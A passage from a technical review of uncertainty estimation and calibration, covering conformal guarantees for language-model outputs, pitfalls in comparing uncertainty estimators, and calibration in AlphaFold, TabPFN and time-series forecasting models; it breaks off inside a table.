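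The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A particular set of 99 questions can give a threshold that is too lenient or too strict, so the true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### Sampling until the set is large enough

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling answers one at a time, since scoring every possible piece of text is impossible. The method discards an answer if it is too similar to one already in the set or if its estimated quality is too low. It stops sampling when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold.

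They explain the idea with a simplified case in which every sample has the same known probability p of being acceptable. To keep the chance of finding no acceptable answer below ε, the system needs

k = ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − p)⌉

samples. For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, that is 7. In practice p is unknown and differs between questions, so Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds by testing many combinations on labelled examples. For each combination, they calculate how probable so few failures would be if the true failure rate were ε. If a combination fails on 4 of 100 questions and ε is 0.1, the probability is about 2.4%, so a single test at the 5% level would accept it. With 5 failures the probability is 5.8%, and the test would reject it. Testing many combinations at once calls for a stricter standard.

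This gives a stronger guarantee than the basic method. With 95% confidence, the particular thresholds the developer gets have a failure rate of at most ε.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, allowing up to 20 samples for each. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by counting samples.

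The correctness function determines what counts as a failure, though. In the X-ray test, a report was acceptable if an automatic labelling program assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. A summary was acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a human one. The guarantee therefore concerns matching labels and overlapping words, and a summary can share most of its words with a good one and still get a fact wrong. A correctness function that is too generous undermines the guarantee, but Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with one that is too strict, which only makes the sets larger than necessary.

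The method also can't return an answer that the model never produces. If all 20 samples are unacceptable on 15% of questions, no stopping rule can bring the failure rate below 15%. If the target is lower than that, the calibration should find no valid thresholds, so the developer at least learns that the target is out of reach.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A set of 10 alternative reports is of little use to someone who wanted one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make a single answer less specific until it is safe to assert. Their system splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a threshold.

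To set the threshold, they first find the lowest cutoff for each labelled answer that removes every false claim. Suppose a biography has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim scoring 3 is false. The cutoff must be just above 3, which also removes the true claim scoring 1. They then use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these cutoffs as the threshold, as before. The promise is that at least 1 − α of the edited answers contain no false claims. It applies to whole answers because a long report probably contains an error somewhere even if each of its claims is 95% reliable.

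Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, raising the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. A similar increase on maths problems required deleting about a tenth.

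The best-performing score counted how many of five further answers contained the same claim. Like other measures of sampling agreement, it misses errors that the model repeats. Calibration can only account for these errors by raising the threshold, which also removes true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the output may be uninformative or even empty.

An edited answer can also be accurate without being helpful. GPT-4's original text about "John Estes" listed four people of that name, including an American football player. The edited version described only a blues musician, which would still count as correct but would tell a reader nothing about the football player.

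Deletion is especially awkward for reasoning, because removing one step can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to steps that depend on each other. The system in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) samples several complete answers instead of editing one, discards those whose overall score is too low, and picks at random from the rest, with "I don't know" always an option.

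In their experiments, each of 20 sampled answers had a weight of 0.9/20 = 0.045 and the refusal had a weight of 0.1. If 5 answers pass the threshold, the chance of refusing is

0.1 / (0.1 + 5 × 0.045) ≈ 0.31

If all 20 pass, it is 0.10, and if none pass, it is 1. The system therefore refuses mainly on prompts where the model rarely produces a high-scoring answer.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with a version of claim deletion, using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biography prompts and 500 maths problems. Both methods met their targets for factual accuracy. On maths, claim deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while the new method lost completeness more slowly. On biographies, the answers the new method gave kept more of their quality at strict targets, but claim deletion scored higher overall because GPT-5.4, which judged the answers, rated a heavily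 edited biography above a refusal. The biographies that the new method provided were also slightly more likely to contain errors than those from claim deletion.

That last result points to a weakness in both guarantees, which count a refusal or an empty answer as correct. Suppose a system with a 90% target receives 100 prompts, refuses 60, and gets 10 of the other 40 wrong. It has met its target, but a quarter of its answers were wrong. A user who sees "90% guaranteed" beside an answer will almost certainly read it as a claim about that answer.

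### An average that hides the hard questions

The promised rate is also an average over questions. If 80% of questions concern well-known people and 20% concern obscure ones, a system that succeeds on 95% of the first group and 70% of the second has an overall rate of

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but it is badly misleading for anyone asking about an obscure person. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that, after claim deletion, answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training text.

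No method can fully repair this. Without strong assumptions about the data, a guarantee that holds exactly for every individual question requires sets so large that they are useless. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee the rate within groups that the developer chooses in advance, such as areas of medicine. They replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt, and fit it by quantile regression. For α = 0.1, a score above the fitted threshold costs 0.9 per unit of distance and a score below it costs 0.1. Moving the threshold up slightly saves 0.9 for every score above it and adds 0.1 for every score below, so the cost is lowest when

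0.9 × (share above) = 0.1 × (share below)

which puts a tenth of the scores above the threshold. Including an indicator for each group in the regression produces this balance within each group as well as overall.

Filtering still deletes much of the text. On medical questions with a 90% target, filtering with the standard agreement score kept only 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a combination of four scores.

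They also tried lowering the target when a prompt required it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine would have lost nearly all of its text at a 90% target, but kept nearly all of it at 63%. The levels their system issued ranged mostly from 50% to 85%, and when they grouped answers by level, the share without errors was close to the level issued. In effect, the method produced calibrated confidence. This is more honest than a fixed 90% that leaves almost nothing to read, but at 63% more than one in three such answers may contain a false claim, which is a poor standard for medical advice.

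Grouping doesn't help when users start asking different questions. If half of the prompts in the example above are now about obscure people, the success rate falls to 82.5%. The threshold stays the same, and the procedure can't detect the drop unless someone labels new answers. Quach and colleagues exclude such shifts from their guarantee. They also exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones, which is how people often use chatbots. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones can correct for some known shifts, but Quach and colleagues didn't test this.

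It is hard to define a suitable calibration set for a general chatbot, because its users ask about nearly everything and next month's questions may not resemble last month's. A hospital department that asks the same model the same kind of question every day can define one much more easily.

### Why robot planning suits the method

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker et al., 2023) lists uncertainty as one of the main obstacles to using these models in robots, partly because human instructions are often ambiguous. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "bring the cup" when there are three cups on the table. A language model assigns a probability to each of five options: one for each cup, one for fetching something else, and "none of these". The robot keeps every option whose probability meets a threshold, which the developer has calibrated on 99 similar instructions with known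 intentions. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Most of the difficulties with free text disappear here. The system can score every option, and the list always includes a right answer because one option is "none of these". Labels are easy to get because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. A set of two or three actions is also useful because the system can turn it into a short question that the person can answer in a second, whereas a set of three conflicting medical reports would leave its reader with more work.

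The guarantee also extends to the robot's behaviour, because whenever the set contains the intended action, the robot either does it at once or offers it as a choice. If people choose correctly, the robot selects the intended action on at least 90% of instructions. The score affects only how often the robot has to ask.

If each step of a five-step task has its own 90% guarantee, the chance that every set contains the right action could be as low as 50%, because the five 10% failure rates may add up. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks and scoring each task by its worst step. Even then, the robot's actions change the situations it meets later, and Firoozi and colleagues single out this feedback as a source of distribution shift. A robot that works in one kitchen on familiar tasks fits the exchangeability assumption much better than one that moves between homes.

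### What set size says about the model

A conformal guarantee is not evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. The 90% guarantee would hold even if we replaced the model's probabilities with random numbers, because the right answer to a new question would still be equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. The sets would then contain nine out of every ten options on average.

The size of the sets is therefore more informative about the uncertainty score than the guarantee is. Chen and colleagues propose comparing scores by set size at the same target. They argue that a score that places high confidence in false answers will need larger sets to reach the target, and that in extreme cases the sets will become too large to be useful.

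This works only if confident errors are common enough. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 on 12 of 99 calibration questions, and at least 0.60 on the other 87. The 90th smallest score is then 0.99, so the sets must include every option with a probability of 0.01 or more. If there are only 8 such errors, the 90th smallest score is at most 0.40, so no set contains more than one option. The confident errors, which affect about 8% of questions, fit within the permitted 10%. The sets look ideal, but nothing in them warns users about those errors.

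Raising the target to 95% would expose the problem, because an 8% error rate exceeds the 5% allowed and the sets would have to grow. A developer who reports that a system meets a 90% target should therefore also report set sizes at several targets, or the shares of text deleted and prompts refused. Those figures depend on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas a score made of random numbers would also meet the 90% target.

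## Why do studies disagree about which estimator works best?

Most studies compare uncertainty estimators by AUROC or calibration error, and their results often conflict. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, found that P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, had no meaningful relationship with correctness on science questions. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. On long answers from the largest of these models, P(True) beat every method that relies on repeated sampling.

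Studies disagree largely because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should have been about a particular question. LifeEval avoided this problem by using life tables, but no table gives the probability that a model will name the right architect for Canberra. Researchers instead check whether an estimator assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. For free text, they need a correctness function to mark the answers, and two functions can mark the same answer differently.

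### How marking the answers changes the ranking

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight estimators with four models and four sets of questions, and marked the answers with seven correctness functions. Changing only the correctness function changed the estimators' AUROCs and their ranking.

Some of these functions count shared words. ROUGE-L, one of the most common, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in a reference answer. Its F1 version is

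F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the sequence's share of the model's answer and recall is its share of the reference. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.29. Several studies use a threshold of 0.5, which would mark this answer wrong. Other functions compare numerical representations of the two texts or ask another language model to act as a judge.

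Many estimators also penalise long answers, because they multiply token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a six-token answer 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. When the correctness function marks a correct longer answer wrong because of its length, the estimator's low score is counted as successful error detection.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives 50 one-word answers and 50 full sentences, and 40 of each are right. Length carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the correctness function marks all 50 sentences wrong, 40 answers count as right, all of them short, and 60 count as wrong, 50 of them long. Treating length as an uncertainty score now gives

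AUROC = (50 + ½ × 10) / 60 ≈ 0.92

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Answer length was competitive with proper estimators when the correctness function counted shared words or compared representations, but it came last when language models judged the answers. Four people marked each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with them more closely than the other correctness functions did. Using ROUGE-L recall alone removes the dependence on length, but it gives full marks to an answer that lists wrong options alongside the right one, such as "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne".

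A correctness function can make mistakes without changing the ranking, as long as they are random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, consider a function that flips each label with probability p. If right and wrong answers are equally common,

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p

With p = 0.1, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better estimator still scores higher. Santilli and colleagues call such measurements unbiased, which is true of the estimators' ranking but not of their AUROC values.

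Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the correctness function that most favours a given method. For comparison, they averaged results over several model judges. The table shows how often some of their 14 methods placed in the top three. To produce a greedy answer, the software picks the most probable token at every step.

| Method | Averaged judges | Most favourable function |
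|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

The right-hand column shows the most a researcher could gain, because the search picked the best result for each method. It doesn't show that anyone has searched this way on purpose, but a researcher who tries a few functions and reports the one that seems most sensible could get part of the same advantage without noticing.

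Answer length did well even with the averaged judges, though it came last in the other study. Length may sometimes be a real clue to uncertainty if, for instance, a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer. An estimator that correlates with length may therefore do well partly because length is informative.

### How binning changes calibration error

Studies of calibration have to make a further choice, because ECE depends on how the researcher groups the confidences. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.92 confidence, all of them right, and 50 with 0.98 confidence, of which 45 are right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1. Accuracy and average confidence in that bin are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the boundary at 0.95 separates the two groups, and

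ECE = 0.5 × |1 − 0.92| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.98| = 0.08

The perfect score from ten bins is misleading because all five errors are among the model's most confident answers. The AUROC is about 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Using as many bins as possible isn't the solution. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with slightly different confidences, all close to 0.95, and each answer has its own bin. The expected gap in each bin is about

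0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

so the ECE is about 0.095, although the true calibration error is zero.

Müller and colleagues found a case in their own results where the less informative confidences had the better ECE. They plotted accuracy against confidence for two sets of results. The first plot showed a clear relationship and the second showed none, but the second set had the better ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC. They therefore recommend publishing such plots alongside the scores.

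### What the large comparisons of 2026 found

Müller and colleagues analysed 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven sets of science and maths questions. They sampled ten responses per prompt and compared four methods of estimating confidence. Agreement among the sampled responses was the best calibrated. Stated confidence was mostly high and uninformative, though somewhat better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Multiplying the confidences of all the tokens gave values near zero for long responses. For example, the product for 500 tokens at 0.99 each is below 0.01.

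The test made agreement easy to measure because each response ended in a number or a verdict on a listed option, which a program could compare. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that grouping open-ended answers by meaning is much harder.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, maths problems and programming tasks. Two graph-based methods, one of them the eigenvalue score, did best overall across seven metrics. But the best method for one model could be a poor choice for another, as these AUROCs for answers without written reasoning show.

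| Model and task | Graph eigenvalues | Probability of the answer | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trivia | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trivia | 0.815 | 0.618 | 0.523 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, programming | 0.604 | 0.585 | 0.357 |

On both tasks, P(True) was the best of these three methods for the Qwen model and the worst for the Llama model. The programming scores are less precise, with margins of about 0.04 to 0.05, because that set has only 164 problems. Ou and colleagues suggest that methods like P(True) depend on how well a model can assess its own output. Both models are small, so the table doesn't show which method would suit a frontier model.

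The study also found that reasoning before answering improved the methods' average ranking performance by 33% on maths and 4.5% on trivia, but lowered it by 2% on programming. Some of the improvement on maths probably reflects better answers rather than better uncertainty estimates, because the average combines AUROC with two metrics that tend to rise when the model gets more questions right. One of them, the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly equals the model's accuracy when the uncertainty score is random. With reasoning, one estimator for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.50 on maths, no better than chance, but its precision-recall score was 0.71. Without reasoning, its precision-recall score was 0.02, mainly because the model solved so few problems.

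Answer length affects which method works best, as well as how answers are marked. Models often give identical short answers even at a temperature of 1, so semantic entropy is zero. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, multiple-choice answers formed 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Methods that use token probabilities did better on short answers. On long answers, methods that compare meanings had the best AUROCs in small and medium models, but P(True) did better in models with 26 to 72 billion parameters.

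### How much do temperature and sample size matter?

Many studies sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) varied both settings for a version of semantic entropy adapted to function calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 increased the AUROC by up to 0.04, but raising it further undid the improvement. Using 30 samples instead of 10 increased the AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples did no better than 30.

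These small changes were enough to affect the ranking. After tuning, the semantic entropy method matched or slightly beat the probability of the greedy answer on tasks where a suitable function existed, but stayed behind on the others. Researchers who tune their new method and leave the older ones at their default settings could therefore report an advantage that comes only from the tuning.

More samples seem to help calibration more than discrimination. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), going from 5 to 25 samples improved a Llama model's calibration but barely changed its AUROC. The calibration gains began to level off after about ten samples.

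A temperature of 1 is a reasonable default for measuring uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on questions about images, and most of the existing methods did best near 1. A developer can still use a lower temperature to write the answer the user sees. Müller and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, so their comparison can't show whether another setting would have changed how the methods ranked.

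### What should an estimator estimate?

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same settings, because the methods measure different things. Ou and colleagues trace variation in a model's output to four sources: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure that turns those probabilities into text. A method that rewords the question and one that samples repeatedly from the same wording can therefore give different rankings even if neither contains a mistake.

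Researchers also disagree about how to define the two traditional kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates the problem with a learner that has worked out that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, the learner's is at its maximum. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. Under a third definition, it depends on how much similar training data the learner has seen, so it could be anywhere in between.

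Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be nearly interchangeable in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods, including ensembles of image classifiers, in which the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999.

Kirchhof and colleagues mainly object that the distinction is unstable in conversation, where the same uncertainty can change from aleatoric to reducible or back. When AbstentionBench leaves out the dog's weight, a model that has to answer immediately can't reduce its uncertainty about the dose, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model can ask for the weight, the uncertainty becomes reducible. Uncertainty that seemed reducible can also turn out to be irreducible if the model searches for a missing fact and finds nothing. They therefore want researchers to study uncertainty from underspecified requests, follow-up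 questions that reduce it, and ways to explain the remaining doubt in words.

These examples show that the distinction depends on what the model can do next, such as search or ask questions. That is a good reason to state these conditions, but a weaker reason to abandon the distinction. The high correlations may also reflect poor estimators rather than a fault in the concepts.

Liang and colleagues instead ask what an uncertainty score should predict. They distinguish this target from the criterion for deciding whether an output meets it and from the metric for scoring the estimator. Most studies choose correctness as the target, often without stating the criterion. Other possible targets include whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document and whether a question is underspecified.

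Suppose a user uploads a memo that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital. The answer is supported by the memo but factually wrong, so an estimator of factual error should flag it and an estimator of unsupported claims should not. A test of factual correctness would penalise the second estimator for correctly leaving the answer unflagged. The model's best response also depends on which problem the estimator detects, because a model should revise an unsupported answer but ask for clarification when a question is unclear.

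### Which remedies would help?

One remedy is to use several judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single model judge, an estimator's measured performance could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. They propose using judges with different models and prompts, calculating the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halve the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little benefit.

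Averaging across judges reduces random errors and individual quirks, but not errors that all the judges share. If every judge is too lenient towards a certain writing style, adding more judges won't help. Santilli and colleagues warn that writing style could distort comparisons involving stated confidence, and that a method could look better than it is if the same model also acts as the judge. They recommend checking judges against human markers before using them on a new task.

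Tasks with exact checks don't need judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programs that must pass a set of tests and texts that must satisfy formal constraints. These tasks would also broaden the evidence, since 11 of the 14 earlier studies they list used question answering. But an estimator that works well on programming tasks may not work well on factual questions, and they found no method that was best in every setting.

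They also scrambled the words of a passage before asking a question about it. A good uncertainty score should rise as more of the words are moved, and researchers can test this without marking any answers. However, the test measures something narrower than error detection. Answer length did very well on it, so a good result is weak evidence that an estimator can detect ordinary mistakes.

A study would address selective choices of settings more directly by publishing its rankings for several correctness functions, thresholds, temperatures and numbers of samples, and its ECE for several numbers of bins. Readers would then see whether a method leads under only one combination. They would still need human marking or exact checks to tell which correctness function to trust.

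Ielanskyi and colleagues propose summarising results from many experiments with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each experiment counts as a game between two methods, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method does better in a given experiment. The ratings depend on which experiments are included, so a collection dominated by trivia questions will favour methods that work well on them. A developer building a programming assistant would do better to use ratings calculated from programming tasks alone.

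## Do foundation models for other kinds of data do better?

Researchers also use large pretrained models to predict the shapes of proteins, missing values in tables and future values of time series. If those models' uncertainty estimates are accurate, size and pretraining alone can't explain why language models' estimates fail. AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, is the weakest example because it performs only one task and barely counts as a foundation model.

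### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the sequence of residues. It also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue would match one determined by experiment.

LDDT is the measure of accuracy that the score predicts. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) defines it, one takes the pairs of atoms that lie within a set radius of each other in the real structure and finds the share whose distance the prediction gets right. One does this at several tolerances, typically 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), and averages the shares. If a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10 distances right to within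 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, its score is

(0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.775

or 77.5 out of 100.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network at the end of AlphaFold that learns to predict this score. The network learns from how AlphaFold's own predictions score against experimentally solved structures. A pLDDT of 90 therefore means an expected accuracy score of 90, not a 90% chance of being right.

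DeepMind checked the scores on structures released after the training data ended. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared predicted and actual scores for 2.76 million residues and fitted the line

actual score = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

On this line, residues with a pLDDT of 90 have an average score of 88.9, and those with a pLDDT of 50 average 50.3. This calibration is excellent on average, but individual residues vary a good deal around the line. The correlation is 0.73, so pLDDT explains just over half of the variance in the score.

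Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, laid predictions over recently solved crystal structures and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the experimental model. This comparison comes closer to answering what a drug designer needs to know.

| pLDDT | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
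| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Higher confidence goes with smaller errors, but a tenth of the most confident residues were still far from their experimentally measured positions. Some of that discrepancy is real flexibility in the protein, as the bottom row shows. Some of it also arises because pLDDT measures how well a residue is placed relative to its neighbours, rather than its position in the whole protein. If AlphaFold gets two halves of a protein right but the angle between them wrong, every residue can have the right neighbours and still be several ångströms out of place. AlphaFold has a separate score for the overall arrangement, which correlated at 0.85 with the true value in Jumper and colleagues' test.

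AlphaFold's confidence is less useful for choosing between predictions for the same protein. Users usually generate five candidate structures and keep the one with the highest confidence. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) tested this on 100 proteins and found that neither AlphaFold 2 nor AlphaFold 3 reliably picked out the most accurate candidate. A score that mainly reflects how hard a protein is, like the difficulty-based rule that Xia and colleagues simulated for questions, would have the same weakness.

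A protein can also have more than one correct structure, and a confidence score for one structure doesn't show that another exists. *AlphaInterp* (2026) examined 46 pairs of proteins with similar sequences, each containing a region known to adopt different folds. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same fold for both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2.0 Å, compared with 9.3 Å for random regions of the same proteins.

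A low pLDDT score may mean that AlphaFold failed to find the shape of part of a protein, but it may also mean that the part has no fixed shape. Many proteins have such parts, and low pLDDT identifies them well, with an AUROC of 0.897 in Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues' test.

### Tabular data

TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is a prior-data fitted network. Its developers write a program that generates artificial datasets, using many different rules for how the columns relate, and train the network on a huge number of them. For each dataset, the network receives some complete rows and predicts a hidden value in another row. It outputs a probability distribution over possible values, and the training loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true value.

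As in language pretraining, the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Here, those are the frequencies across all simulated datasets that contain the rows shown, so the network learns to give the answer a Bayesian statistician would calculate.

For example, each artificial dataset might be a series of tosses of one coin, whose bias the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Among all the simulated coins that start with three heads, the fourth toss is heads four times out of five, so the network learns to give heads a probability of 0.8. With no tosses it gives 0.5, and after 30 heads in a row it gives 31/32, or about 0.97. Its uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Researchers wanted this from Bayesian neural networks, but here a single network does it without an ensemble.

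The answer is only as good as the simulator. If every real coin is fair, the network will still answer 0.8 after three heads.

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, a classical method that also predicts a distribution. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel defines how similar. Both methods ran on default settings, and each gave 95% intervals, from L to U, for thousands of test cases. The score for an interval is

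(U − L) + 40 × (distance by which the true value falls outside)

Lower scores are better. This is another proper scoring rule, so it doesn't reward intervals that are too narrow or too wide. The table shows some of the median scores over 20 runs, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, with the part due to misses in brackets.

| Problem | Training rows | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
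| Griewank (test function) | 100 | 0.111 (0.000) | 2.460 (0.190) |
| Rosenbrock (test function) | 400 | 1.588 (0.394) | 0.500 (0.033) |
| Buckling (engineering formula) | 40 | 1.567 (1.523) | 0.656 (0.001) |
| Buckling (engineering formula) | 160 | 0.056 (0.031) | 0.155 (0.002) |
| Elevators (real data) | 720 | 1.685 (0.413) | 1.327 (0.297) |
| Pumadyn (real data) | 1,280 | 0.950 (0.085) | 1.137 (0.231) |

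Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process is consistently better. The Gaussian process did far better on Griewank, whose shape suits its default kernel. It did much worse on Rosenbrock, but changing the kernel improved it considerably, so TabPFN's lead there is partly due to a default kernel that suits Rosenbrock poorly.

On the buckling task with 40 rows, the Gaussian process made more accurate predictions than TabPFN, with a typical error of 0.17 compared with 0.42, but its intervals were so narrow that misses accounted for nearly all of its score. TabPFN had the better intervals at that size, but the Gaussian process overtook it on intervals with 160 rows.

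Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the true value, so the scores don't directly show whether the intervals were calibrated. But if errors follow a bell curve, misses should add about a fifth of the interval's width to the score of a calibrated 95% interval. For TabPFN, misses added less than a tenth of the width on the artificial problems in the table and over a quarter on the real datasets. Its intervals were probably too wide on the artificial problems and, unless large errors are unusually common, somewhat too narrow on the real datasets.

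### Time series

A time-series forecaster predicts values such as tomorrow's electricity demand. Most recent pretrained forecasters output quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. In an example from *t₀* (2026), which introduces one such model, a buyer who stocks up to the 0.9 quantile of demand expects to run short one time in ten. The range from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile is an 80% interval, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it.

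Training uses the same asymmetric loss that Cherian and colleagues used to set thresholds. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much per unit of error as one that is too high, so the average loss is lowest when a tenth of outcomes exceed the forecast. Summing the loss over several quantile levels scores most of the distribution.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five pretrained forecasters on six datasets, including blood glucose, crime and online reviews. For each of nine quantiles, they measured the gap between the quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted value, then averaged the gaps. The average was generally close to or below 5 percentage points, smaller than for two conventional methods. The forecasters weren't systematically overconfident except on monthly patent counts,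 where every method was.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) ran a larger test, with 14 forecasters on 55 dataset configurations, and found the same average accuracy but also a problem that the average doesn't show. It calculated the gap in three ways: over all forecasts together, separately for each step into the future, and for each combination of step and predicted value.

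| Forecaster | All together | By step | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Finer divisions raise the measured error partly through noise, as extra bins do for ECE. Noise accounts for roughly half or more of the last increase, by the paper's estimate. The rest is real miscalibration, which can be large where a user most needs the forecast. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, instead of the expected 10%. Errors in the opposite direction at low pollution levels cancelled these out in the overall figure.

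Sundial did worst, with 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes. It generates samples of possible futures, and its training doesn't directly score the probabilities they imply. This fits the idea that the training loss matters, but Sundial is only one model. Chronos-T5 turns values into tokens and trains on cross-entropy, as a language model does, yet its overall error was twice that of Chronos-Bolt, which outputs quantiles. TabPFN's time-series version also trains on cross-entropy and had an error of only 0.063, so the choice between cross-entropy and a quantile loss can't be the whole explanation.

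### What language lacks

These models are better calibrated partly because their outputs have a fixed form, researchers can measure the truth, and training scores a whole range of possible outcomes against it.

| Model | Form of the output | Source of the truth | What training scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's confidence network | A score for each residue | Solved structures | Predicted accuracy against actual accuracy |
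| TabPFN | A distribution for one value | The simulator | Probability of the hidden value |
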